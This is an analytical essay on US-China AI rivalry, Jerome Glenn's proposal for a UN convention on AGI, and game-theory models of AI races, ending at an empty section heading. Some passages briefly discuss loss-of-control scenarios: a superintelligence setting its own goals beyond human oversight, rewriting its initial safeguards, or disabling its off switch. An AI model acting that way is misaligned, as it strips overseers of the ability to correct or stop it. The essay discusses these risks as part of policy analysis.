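# US-China Rivalry over AI and the Prospects for a United Nations Convention on AGI

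## The proposal and the terms it uses

The United States and China lead in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the other as its main competitor. One idea for containing that competition is a United Nations treaty on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of intellectual tasks. The term has no agreed legal definition, and people in the field disagree about whether AGI already exists.

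An early version of the idea comes from the futurist Jerome Glenn, who runs The Millennium Project, a Washington think tank that polls experts around the world on long-range problems. In *Zero-Sum Power Politics vs. Synergetic Politics for Human Security*, Glenn (2023) urged the United States and China to give up "zero-sum" power politics for what he calls synergetic relations. He suggested that they could begin by jointly asking the UN General Assembly for a convention on AGI. A convention is a treaty open to many states that binds only those that join. Much of the short, wide-ranging article lists ten threats to humanity, including nuclear war, gamma-ray bursts and particle accelerators. Glenn drew up the list after an informal request from the office of the UN Secretary-General, and he singles out AGI as the nearest of these dangers.

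### Zero-sum, positive-sum and synergetic

A situation is zero-sum when one side's gain always equals the other side's loss, as when two people split ten coins. A situation is positive-sum when some outcomes are better for both sides than others. If the same two people could earn twenty coins by working together but only ten by working apart, they have a reason to cooperate, though they may still fight over how to split the twenty.

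Glenn uses "zero-sum" more loosely than this. He means a way of doing politics, the pursuit of power over rivals, and he thinks more wars are probably inevitable if the world continues this way. He does not work out what either country would gain or lose from any particular choice.

"Synergetic" comes from Buckminster Fuller, the American designer and inventor. Fuller liked to say that a wheel inside a box is not much use, while a wheel under a box makes a wheelbarrow. Only the relationship between the parts has changed. RW Gray Projects' *101.00 Definition* reproduces Fuller's formal definition, which is the behaviour of a whole system that cannot be predicted from the behaviour of its separate parts. In Fuller's example, you could not tell from a single stone that it will attract another stone.

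That definition also covers harmful results, such as an arms race, which two countries produce between them and which a study of either one alone would miss. Glenn clearly means beneficial results. He later describes benefits "unattainable through unilateral approaches" in *Multilateral Solutions for a Better Tomorrow*, from the South Asia Foresight Network (SAFN), an arm of The Millennium Project. So a synergetic relationship, in his sense, produces something of value that neither party could produce alone. This is narrower than a positive-sum relationship. When two countries trade shoes for wheat that each could have produced at home for more money, both gain, but the trade produces nothing new.

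### The matrix and a US-China cell

Glenn suggests finding such relationships with a "synergetic matrix", a table with the same countries down the side and across the top. The user fills each cell with possible joint gains for that pair of countries. The printed example covers eight South Asian states (28 pairs) and is blank apart from two numbered cells. Cell 1 is for the synergetic relations India could have with Pakistan. The choice of region follows from earlier work by Abeyagoonasekera, Glenn and Bowes (2023), who asked in *Synergetic Thinking for the Absence of Multilateralism in South Asia* whether a rising India would play the usual power games or lead a move away from them.

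Glenn suggests two projects for the United States and China. One is a climate programme with a goal like the Apollo moon landings and a research body like NASA, which other countries could join. The other is the joint resolution on AGI. The table below puts both into a US-China cell. The projects are Glenn's, and the other two columns give the reasoning that the idea of synergy seems to require.

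| Joint project | What either country can do alone | What takes both |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-year climate goal and a shared research programme | Cut its own emissions while the other's go on warming the same atmosphere | A fall in the world's carbon dioxide level, led by the two largest emitters |
| A joint General Assembly resolution on an AGI convention | Regulate its own companies and worry that the other side's will pull ahead | Limits that neither side's companies escape |

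There is a decent case for starting with these two countries. The June 2025 slides *Future of AGI* (Glenn, 2025) list ten leading developers whose main goal is AGI, of which six are American-owned and four are Chinese.

The climate half of the cell has a discouraging history. The Millennium Project's *A US-China 10-year Apollo-like Goal on Climate Change* (2014) called on the two countries to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide from 400 to 350 parts per million within ten years, partly to build trust between them. On the website OpenMind, Glenn listed technologies for such a programme, including carbon capture, solar power satellites, magnetic levitation trains and meat grown without animals. The two governments did announce emissions targets together in November 2014, but no joint programme on the Apollo scale followed, and after ten years the level was above 420 parts per million. The joint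 gain may have been real, but proposing the project publicly and in some detail was not enough to make it happen. The matrix leaves out what a project would cost, which side would gain more from it, and why the two countries have not already done it.

### Narrow, general and super

Glenn's proposal depends on distinguishing three kinds of AI. Narrow AI serves a limited purpose, so a program that diagnoses cancer cannot drive a car. The 2023 article defines AGI as a general-purpose system that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new and complex problems at least as well as people do. In a longer paper, *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, Glenn imagines a system that searches the world for information, telephones people to interview them and rewrites itself to become more intelligent, while humans still set its goals.

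Artificial superintelligence (ASI) usually means AI far beyond human ability in nearly all fields. Glenn's definition also requires that ASI set its own goals, outside human control and understanding. (The US government has used "super intelligence" in a different sense since September 2026, as its name for AI in general.) In a later essay, *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, Glenn compares narrow AI to young children, whose parents decide their clothes and bedtimes; AGI to teenagers; and ASI to adults, whom their parents no longer control.

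Glenn admits that the lines are blurry. In 2023 he placed ChatGPT in a grey area between narrow and general, along with Gato, a DeepMind system that could perform 604 different tasks. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Franzen's (2026) *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, draws the line differently, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on usefulness at work and does not require a system to edit its own code. *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, from Glenn's own organisation, the Millennium Project, also describes AGI by performance alone, as AI that could match or exceed people across most cognitive domains. A model that can do most office work but changes only when engineers retrain it would be AGI under OpenAI's definition but not under Glenn's. Whoever drafts a convention has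 to decide whether it covers such a model.

Glenn argues that AGI should be regulated before it exists. In his account, a system that can improve itself might turn into ASI, and nobody knows how quickly. According to the longer paper, this could happen almost immediately, after some years, or never. Once it happens, people can no longer correct the system, so their last good chance to shape it is in the design of the AGI that comes before, in what Glenn calls its initial conditions. His examples include safety standards that apply before anyone connects an AGI to the internet, continuous audits that can pause the system, and a rule that it cannot disable its own off switch. Companies and states racing each other will be tempted to skip such measures, so the rules have to bind all of them. The Millennium Project's *Briefing Sheet on Governing AGI* (2024) considers existing rules inadequate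 because texts such as the EU's AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety by 28 governments, deal with narrow AI.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that initial conditions last, since a system that can rewrite its code might rewrite those too. Glenn wavers on this, writing in one place that the initial conditions "will determine or at least influence" how ASI turns out, and influencing is a much weaker claim than determining. The 2023 list of conditions and rules is also far too rough to put in a treaty. It includes Asimov's three laws, which come from science fiction, and next to the off-switch rule Glenn notes that there are probably cases where it would be undesirable and asks what to do about them.

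Some critics conclude that regulation is premature and would hold back useful inventions. Glenn answers in the later essay that licensing systems and a UN agency would take years to set up, and that nothing stops innovation in the meantime. This is a fair reply to the worry about innovation, but a weaker one to the worry that nobody yet knows what the rules should say. Still, if the rules are that hard to draft, it isn't obvious that waiting would help.

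### From a resolution to a treaty

A General Assembly resolution cannot quite create the convention, though Glenn writes of a resolution "to create" it. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, may discuss almost anything and make recommendations. It has no general power to impose duties on states, except in the UN's internal matters, such as its budget. The Security Council can impose such duties in matters of peace and security, but the United States and China both hold vetoes there.

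The Assembly can start negotiations by passing a resolution that serves as the negotiating mandate. The mandate sets the subject of the talks and who conducts them, often a committee open to all member states. Delegates then negotiate a text, which the Assembly or a diplomatic conference adopts. Adoption fixes the wording but does not bind any state. Governments that support the text then sign it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules, a state that has signed subject to ratification must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join.

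A state fully joins a treaty by ratifying it, which means formally accepting its obligations. An American president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, and in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. The treaty enters into force, or becomes binding, usually after a set number of states have ratified it, and it binds only the states that joined. Some arms-control treaties have entered into force within months of signature, while others have remained out of force for decades.

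The joint resolution would commit the United States and China to less than it sounds, because they could sponsor it, negotiate for six years, sign the resulting convention and never ratify it. Its value would be mainly political, since it would show other governments that the two countries with the leading AI companies wanted the talks. A convention with 150 members but without those two would be worse, because it would not bind the home governments of any of the ten developers on Glenn's list.

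In the later essay, Glenn refines his request and asks for a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. In 2025, an expert panel he chaired for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly asked for the same thing. The Council is a body of former Assembly presidents and has no power to bind states. A framework is quicker to agree on because it postpones the hardest bargaining, which may also matter most for safety.

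### The timing problem

In the 2023 article, Glenn estimated that it could take ten years or more to agree on initial conditions for AGI, conclude a convention, and then set up a system of global governance. He also wrote that AGI could exist within ten years, and that some experts thought it possible before the end of the decade. If talks had opened on the day the article appeared, the system would have been ready around the middle of 2033 or later, and by then AGI might have existed for several years. The longer paper gives wider ranges, "ten, twenty, or more years" for the treaty and its governance system and ten to twenty for AGI, so AGI could still arrive first.

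Glenn recognizes this gap and treats it as the reason to start at once, which is sensible because every year of delay makes it worse. But starting at once does not close it. By his own numbers, the plan works only if AGI arrives late or diplomats move much faster than he expects.

In later statements Glenn has shortened both his estimate of the time until AGI and the time he allows for diplomacy. In the June 2025 slides he writes that AGI could well be five or fewer years away, and he calls for a new EU law for AGI, national licensing systems and a General Assembly session leading to an international agency, all within three years. He cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, as saying that it may be impossible but people have to try. He does not explain why diplomacy that seemed in 2023 to need ten years should now take three. Glenn (2026) repeated the call for a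 framework convention in January 2026. By August The Millennium Project (2026) was warning that people might face multiple AIs more capable than themselves "within the next few years". Glenn said in an interview recorded that July that there were already signs of emerging ASI, according to *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (Di Berardo, 2026).

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed (Revell 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Neither man gave a definition or a test, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that no generally accepted test exists.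 On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between steps. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Brockman may well be right by the charter's definition. The case is weaker by Glenn's definition, which requires a system that improves itself without humans. Fried reports that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, which is a step in that direction, but OpenAI still ran the training. Either way, if diplomats began negotiating a convention now, it would probably have to govern systems already in use as well as the step from AGI to ASI. Drafting would be easier in one respect, because drafters could examine existing systems, but companies and governments would also have existing interests to protect.

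### Three claims in one

Glenn's argument runs together three claims that need separate evidence:

1. The rivalry between the United States and China over AI is not really zero-sum.
2. Their leaders can come to see this.
3. A UN convention is the right thing for them to build when they do.

The main support for the 2023 article's claim about the rivalry is the shared danger. If an uncontrolled AI would ruin both countries, both want to avoid that outcome, so strictly speaking the situation cannot be zero-sum. How much this matters depends on how likely each side thinks the disaster is and how much it values being ahead if the disaster never comes.

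The claim about leaders rests on education. Glenn wants university schools of international affairs to teach synergetic analysis alongside power politics, and business schools to teach "synergetic advantage" alongside competitive advantage. He offers no evidence that such courses change what governments do. Even if they do, most of today's students who reach high office will get there long after the ten years are up. Leaders also may not need the lesson. In the later essay, Glenn himself credits the nuclear agreements of the Cold War to a shared fear of an arms race out of control, and the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals both before and after they signed them.

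Someone could accept everything else and still prefer another arrangement to the convention. The 2023 article contains seven possible models for governing AGI, and Glenn finds problems with nearly all of them. He thinks an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would probably be too static. He thinks a new kind of decentralised institution could be the most effective model, but calls it the hardest to establish. Di Berardo reports that by July 2026 Glenn was also talking about quiet moves toward a regulatory agreement between the United States and China alone. Such an agreement would not need an Assembly vote or worldwide ratification, but it would bind only those two countries.

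## What game theory says about whether the AI race is zero-sum

Glenn claims that the rivalry between the United States and China is not really zero-sum. This is the easiest part of his argument to check on paper, using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. By game theory's definitions, Glenn is almost certainly right. But this settles less than he hopes, because two states can race each other into disaster even in a game that is far from zero-sum.

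### Why both sides race when restraint would pay both

In a simple model, two states, A and B, must each choose whether to race towards advanced AI or restrain themselves. If both restrain themselves, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend a great deal and neither gets ahead. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. These numbers are invented to make the argument easy to follow. In each cell of the table, State A's payoff comes first.

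| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a zero-sum game, the two states' payoffs would add up to the same total in every cell. Here they total 6 if both restrain and only 2 if both race, so both states would gain from cooperating. But each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each.

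Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which two suspects each gain by betraying the other, though both would do better if both kept quiet. Mutual racing is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. A president could read Glenn, give up zero-sum thinking and agree that restraint would be better for everyone, and still have a reason to race.

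Playing the game repeatedly can change this. Suppose each state holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. A state that cheats by racing first gains 2 in that round (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Let *w* be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one. Restraint is worth 3/(1−*w*) in total, and cheating is worth 5 + *w*/(1−*w*), so restraint is worth at least as much as cheating if *w* is at least (5−3)/(5−1) = 0.5. If each round lasts a year, a government that cares about next year at least half as much as this year gains nothing by cheating.

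But there may be no next round. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, point out that the arrival of AGI would be a one-time event that ends the game. The weight a state puts on the next round must therefore include the chance that the round happens. If a state discounts next year by 10% and sees a 40% chance that someone builds AGI before then, its weight is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is just enough to sustain restraint. If the chance is 50%, the weight falls to 0.45, which is too low. The shorter timelines that Glenn now accepts would therefore make an agreement harder to keep, as well as harder to finish in time.

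Some people would reject the table altogether because they think fast AI progress on both sides is better than restraint on both sides. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind. Two players who both develop unsafely get 2 each per round, while two safe players get 1 each. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and the players have nothing to negotiate. In the paper's game, only the risk of ruin, which builds up with each unsafe step, makes safety worthwhile. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 points each. Two unsafe players each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin, so mutual safety has the higher expected score once the risk of ruin exceeds about 13%.

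### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

The games so far assume that each state cares only about its own payoff. Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and insecurity, doubt this. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco argued that more optimistic scholars misunderstood how the lack of a world government affects states. Nobody will rescue a state from a stronger neighbour, so a partner that gains more from a deal today may be a more dangerous enemy tomorrow. In Grieco's view, states therefore worry most about losing ground relative to others, and will turn down deals that would make them richer.

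In the example, suppose each state subtracts *k* times its rival's payoff from its own, so that it ignores the rival at *k* = 0 and counts the rival's gains as equal losses at *k* = 1. Mutual restraint is then worth 3−3*k* and mutual racing 1−*k*, while racing alone is still worth 5 because the rival gets nothing. To sustain restraint, each state must give the next round a weight of at least (2+3*k*)/(4+*k*), which is 0.5 at *k* = 0, as before, and 0.78 at *k* = 0.5.

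At *k* = 1 it reaches 1, and cooperation fails. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both worth 0, so a state that cheats has no future benefit to lose. Only this version of the game is zero-sum, and no treaty could make both sides better off.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the same formula to AI. It defines a country's security as its own capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times the opponent's, and concludes that competition traps everyone in dangerous development. That conclusion follows from the formula, but the formula has no term for a disaster that hits both countries. The paper omits one because it treats domination by a rival as an immediate threat and losing control of AI as a later one. Most of the conclusion depends on this assumption, which is a guess about what worries governments.

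In 1991, the political scientist Duncan Snidal answered the realists by arguing that relative gains seriously damage cooperation when there are only two states and their game is already a prisoner's dilemma, but do much less damage otherwise. For example, if two of three equal rivals make a deal, both gain on the third and neither falls behind the other. The United States and China are close to the first case, which is a problem for Glenn. Adding 150 other countries to a convention would not help much while all the leading developers belong to these two.

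Robert Powell, writing in the same year, treated the concern with relative gains as a result of the conditions states face rather than a fixed preference. In his model, a state minds its rival's gains when the rival could use them to attack it, and that depends on how costly force is. Chinese progress in vaccine design should therefore worry Washington much less than Chinese progress in automated hacking. It also means *k* can fall without a change in states' preferences, if defences improve or an agreement rules out the most threatening uses. This seems the most useful idea in the debate for Glenn's purposes, because it gives governments practical steps to take.

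*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a commentary by a political scientist, also recommends Powell. It objects that the usual debate hides the obvious point that the division of any good is relative. This would come up at once in talks on AI. Capping computing power at today's levels, for example, would favour whichever country has more of it now, even if the cap made both safer.

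### A disaster that would hit both

Now suppose that racing can cause a disaster, such as a war or a loss of control over AI, that lowers each side's payoff by 20. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Let the chance of disaster be 12% if one state races and 15% if both do. The lone racer now expects 5 − (0.12 × 20) = 2.6, and the other state expects −2.4. If both race, each expects 1 − (0.15 × 20) = −2.

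| What happens | Basic game | Basic game, *k* = 1 | With disaster | With disaster, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A state races alone | 5 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |
| A state restrains alone | 0 | −5 | −2.4 | −5 |
| Both race | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

With the disaster included and *k* at 0, a state does better to match its rival. It gets 3 rather than 2.6 by showing restraint when its rival does, and −2 rather than −2.4 by racing when its rival races, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. This is a stag hunt, named after a story from Rousseau that Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) made famous among students of international relations. Hunters who work together can trap a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. No hunter wants to cheat a reliable partner, but it is hard to know whether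 a partner is reliable. With these numbers, a state should restrain itself only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do so.

Which game the states are in depends on the size of the disaster. If the loss would be less than about 17 points, they are still in a prisoner's dilemma. If it would be more than about 33, restraint is better whatever the rival does, because even the three percentage points of risk added by joining a race reduce a state's expected payoff by more than the 1 point it gains from joining.

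Most of the formal models of 2025 and 2026 have a similar turning point:

- In the RAND model, coming first is worth *A* and coming second *B*, a cautious country has a chance *x* of beating one that accelerates, and acceleration by either country costs both of them *c*. Abraham and colleagues find a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5−*x*)(*A*−*B*) is greater than *c*, and a game with a stable cooperative outcome when it is smaller. If first place is worth 10, second place 2 and *x* is a quarter, the turning point is a cost of 2.
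- An online essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a rule of thumb. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of it is enough to make mutual restraint stable. If it is only as bad as winning is good, the chance has to be 50%.
- Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the danger is low, only racing is an equilibrium. When it is moderate, racing and holding back to a safe pace are both possible, and when it is high, racing drops out. They think that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

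*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also concluded that existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes four possible "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, both will pause if each expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, both pause whatever they expect the other to do. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the state that is behind keeps going to catch up. For evenly matched states that face a winner-takes-all prize and have little doubt that superintelligence is possible, the paper's formulas give Preemption when the harm from a disaster is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, Trust when it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, and Safe Harmony above that. The thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 if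 the states are less sure that superintelligence is possible.

Roussel and colleagues present this as an argument for a moratorium, but a state that "pauses" in their equations keeps developing AI with maximum safety, loses some speed, and can still win the race. The mathematics therefore supports careful development better than it supports a moratorium.

Rivalry makes all this more fragile. In the worked example, a *k* of only 0.08 is enough to turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. At *k* = 0.5, the loss from disaster would have to be about 58, rather than 17, before mutual restraint became stable in a single round. At *k* = 1 no loss is large enough, because a state that loses 20 while its rival also loses 20 counts as having lost nothing. The two *k* = 1 columns in the table are therefore identical. Glenn has a real point here, because a government with a strictly zero-sum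 view of the rivalry would give no weight to a shared danger, however large, and warnings about extinction would not move it.

### Fear and information

States can also end up racing without either wanting to get ahead. Jervis called this the security dilemma. Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes others less safe. If China builds a large AI system to protect itself from American hacking, American officials may reasonably fear that the system will be used to hack them, and respond by building a larger one. Both sides could be telling the truth when they say they only want to defend themselves. As *The Security Dilemma Revisited* summarises the theory, the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether outsiders can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

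Offensive and defensive uses of AI seem hard to tell apart, since a data centre that can run a defensive program can generally run an offensive one. It is much less clear whether AI favours attack or defence. A model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, and defenders can use it too.

In the best-known formal model of an AI race, from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1−*e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind whose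 AI works, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by *µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also adds risk in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so more teams or more enmity leads to less safety.

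The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from their formulas, for two teams when *µ* = 1, meaning the greatest possible advantage in skill counts for as much as dropping every precaution.

| What the teams know | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

Halving enmity lowers the risk in every row, which supports improving relations as a first step. More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a particular reason to cut corners.

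Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. When firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The models differ in what the players can do with information. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and cannot make a deal, so they can use news about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other, and each can hold back for as long as the other does. If both models are roughly right, openness helps states that have agreed to restrain themselves and may hurt states that haven't. If two governments learned in talks how close the race was and then failed to agree, the talks could make the situation worse.

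### The Manhattan trap and the threat of sabotage

Some American writers have called for a government project to build superintelligence first, modeled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. The plan's premises are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept these premises but argue that they lead to a different conclusion.

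If so, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack the data centres or chip factories before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only a few ways for the United States to avoid this, none of them good. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The project might stay secret, but it would need enormous buildings and a lot of electricity, and spies got into the original Manhattan Project. Or China might think it could win the race itself, but then the race would be too close for anyone to have time for safety.

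Winning the race would also endanger the United States. A system that could overpower every other army would be a mortal threat to the country if it lost control of the system, and a jump in ability sudden enough to be decisive would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could probably overpower Congress and the courts. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should show restraint if it sees even an 11% chance that the other will. They therefore think an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

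That figure depends on the payoffs, and in the worked example it was 50%. Katzke and Futerman also give a case that goes against their argument. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. Suppose it also considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as an uncontrolled one. It will then build, because 10% is less than 20%. An agreement would change that decision only if it brought the chance of China building one below 10%.

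A more basic limit is that the argument works only against people who want to race for a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman say that the dominant American aim when they wrote was a general technological lead. Such a lead is less valuable and less dangerous than a decisive advantage, and competition for it may well be an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, describe how the threat of attack could act as a deterrent. Under what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", each power holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project, for example by cyberattack. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, and insist that they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

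In the basic game, suppose that sabotage cuts a lone racer's payoff from 5 to 1. If sabotage succeeds with probability *z*, the expected payoff from racing alone is 5−4*z*, which is no better than mutual restraint once *z* reaches 0.5. The threat of sabotage can therefore deter racing even if success isn't certain, as long as the threat is credible and the rival notices the project in time.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they think deterrence is promising and would slow both sides down, but they doubt it could stop progress for good, and they worry about escalation. If companies protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat would be missiles. This is awkward because the same security also keeps criminals and terrorists from stealing a dangerous model. In a reply cited in *Superintelligence and the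 Triple Risk of an AI Race*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked what would have to change for the scheme to meet the conditions for deterrence.

### The case for racing

The best argument for racing assumes that the winner would gain a decisive, lasting lead and that the rival would cheat on a treaty. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Katzke and Futerman, wrote that states that have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't." *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a pro-racing post that it sets out to rebut: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." If the lead is permanent, cheating can't be punished in later rounds, so the reasoning about repeated play no longer applies. The defeated state also couldn't retaliate as it could after a nuclear strike. If the rival would sign a treaty and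 secretly continue development, the treaty would stop only the side that complied.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this mathematically and finds that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the race. Suppose that deploying AGI costs 1, that it is safe with a probability of 80%, and that failure means a loss of 100 for everyone. A state that deploys first expects 80% of the prize, minus 20 for the risk of disaster and 1 for deployment. A state that lets its rival deploy first gets no prize and still expects to lose 20. Because the risk of disaster subtracts 20 in both cases, it doesn't affect the choice, and a state will deploy for any prize worth more than 1.25. But deployment only has a positive expected value if the prize is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the gap between these figures the "suicide region", and it grows as the disaster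 gets worse.

The incentive to race is even stronger if each state trusts its own engineers to build a safer AGI than its rival's would, though they can't both be right. A state that rates its own AGI as 80% safe and its rival's as 70% safe adds another 10 to its payoff by going first, because it keeps the rival from doing so. Tan calls this gain the "saviour premium". The more such a state fears catastrophe, the more eager it is to race.

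Tan's algebra is sound, but it assumes that the rival will deploy if this state does not. In the stag hunt above, the corresponding assumption would be that the chance of disaster is 12% whether one state races or both do. The disaster would then cancel out of a state's choice if its rival were racing, because joining in would add no risk, but not if its rival were restraining, because the state would create the danger by itself. So Tan explains well why states stay in a bad equilibrium once they are in it, but he doesn't show that the good one doesn't exist. He accepts something like this, and says his model differs from RAND's because RAND's players choose before the race begins and his are already racing.

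By late 2026 a race of some kind is plainly under way, which counts in Tan's favour. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also stop mid-race, and they do if the danger is great enough. Profits in their model rise gradually with capability, while in Tan's the winner takes nearly everything. The disagreement is largely about whether the lead would be decisive. Katzke and Futerman think that gradual progress would let other states keep up or intervene, and that a leap too sudden for this would also be the hardest to control. That seems right, but it is a reason to fear a decisive lead and doesn't make one less likely.

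Tan's remedies are to make developers liable for unsafe deployment and to share the prize. If the state that comes second is guaranteed 40% of the benefits, the prize needed to trigger deployment in the example rises from 1.25 to 6.25. With an even split, no prize is large enough to trigger it. This suggests that in a convention, guaranteed access to the benefits of AGI could matter as much as limits on building it, provided states believed the guarantee.

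*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares the value of keeping an agreement, set at 1, with the expected value of breaking it. Suppose winning is worth 2, losing or a catastrophe is worth 0, and the renewed race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If the other side detects the violation immediately, the cheater has about a 50% chance of winning and an expected value of 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.9, slightly less than from keeping the agreement. If the cheater can work in secret long enough to raise that chance to 80%, the expected value is 1.44, well above 1. Whether a rival would cheat therefore depends mostly on how quickly others could detect it, and so on inspection technology.

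### Where the payoffs come from

All of these models assume a set of payoffs and work out what follows, so they can't establish what the payoffs are. Roussel and colleagues put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys in which AI researchers gave widely differing answers. Changing that figure to 1% produces a different game from the same equations. The value of winning is just as uncertain. One commenter on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggested that a leader might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever, in which case the benefit of winning could be about as large as the harm from a catastrophe.

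The models also tend to treat a country as one person. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American politicians face elections every few years and may sensibly act in their own interest in ways that harm the country in the long run. Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same risks and rewards. Suppose instead that one government in the worked example believes the danger from a lone racer is 6% rather than 12%. It expects 5 − (0.06 × 20) = 3.8 from racing alone, which is better than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, so it races. The other government still believes 12% and would have kept to a deal, but it will race too if it understands its rival. Only evidence about real people can establish what each government believes about the danger and about the other's beliefs.

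## What surveys, experiments and war games show about zero-sum thinking

Glenn's remedy assumes that people often see a rivalry as zero-sum when it isn't, that teaching can correct the mistake, and that governments would then behave differently. Psychologists and political scientists have tested parts of this, though rarely with AI as the subject. They have good evidence that the mistake is common, but much less that teaching corrects it. One way of trying to correct it, asking people to see things from the rival's side, sometimes makes them more hostile.

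### Who thinks in zero-sum terms

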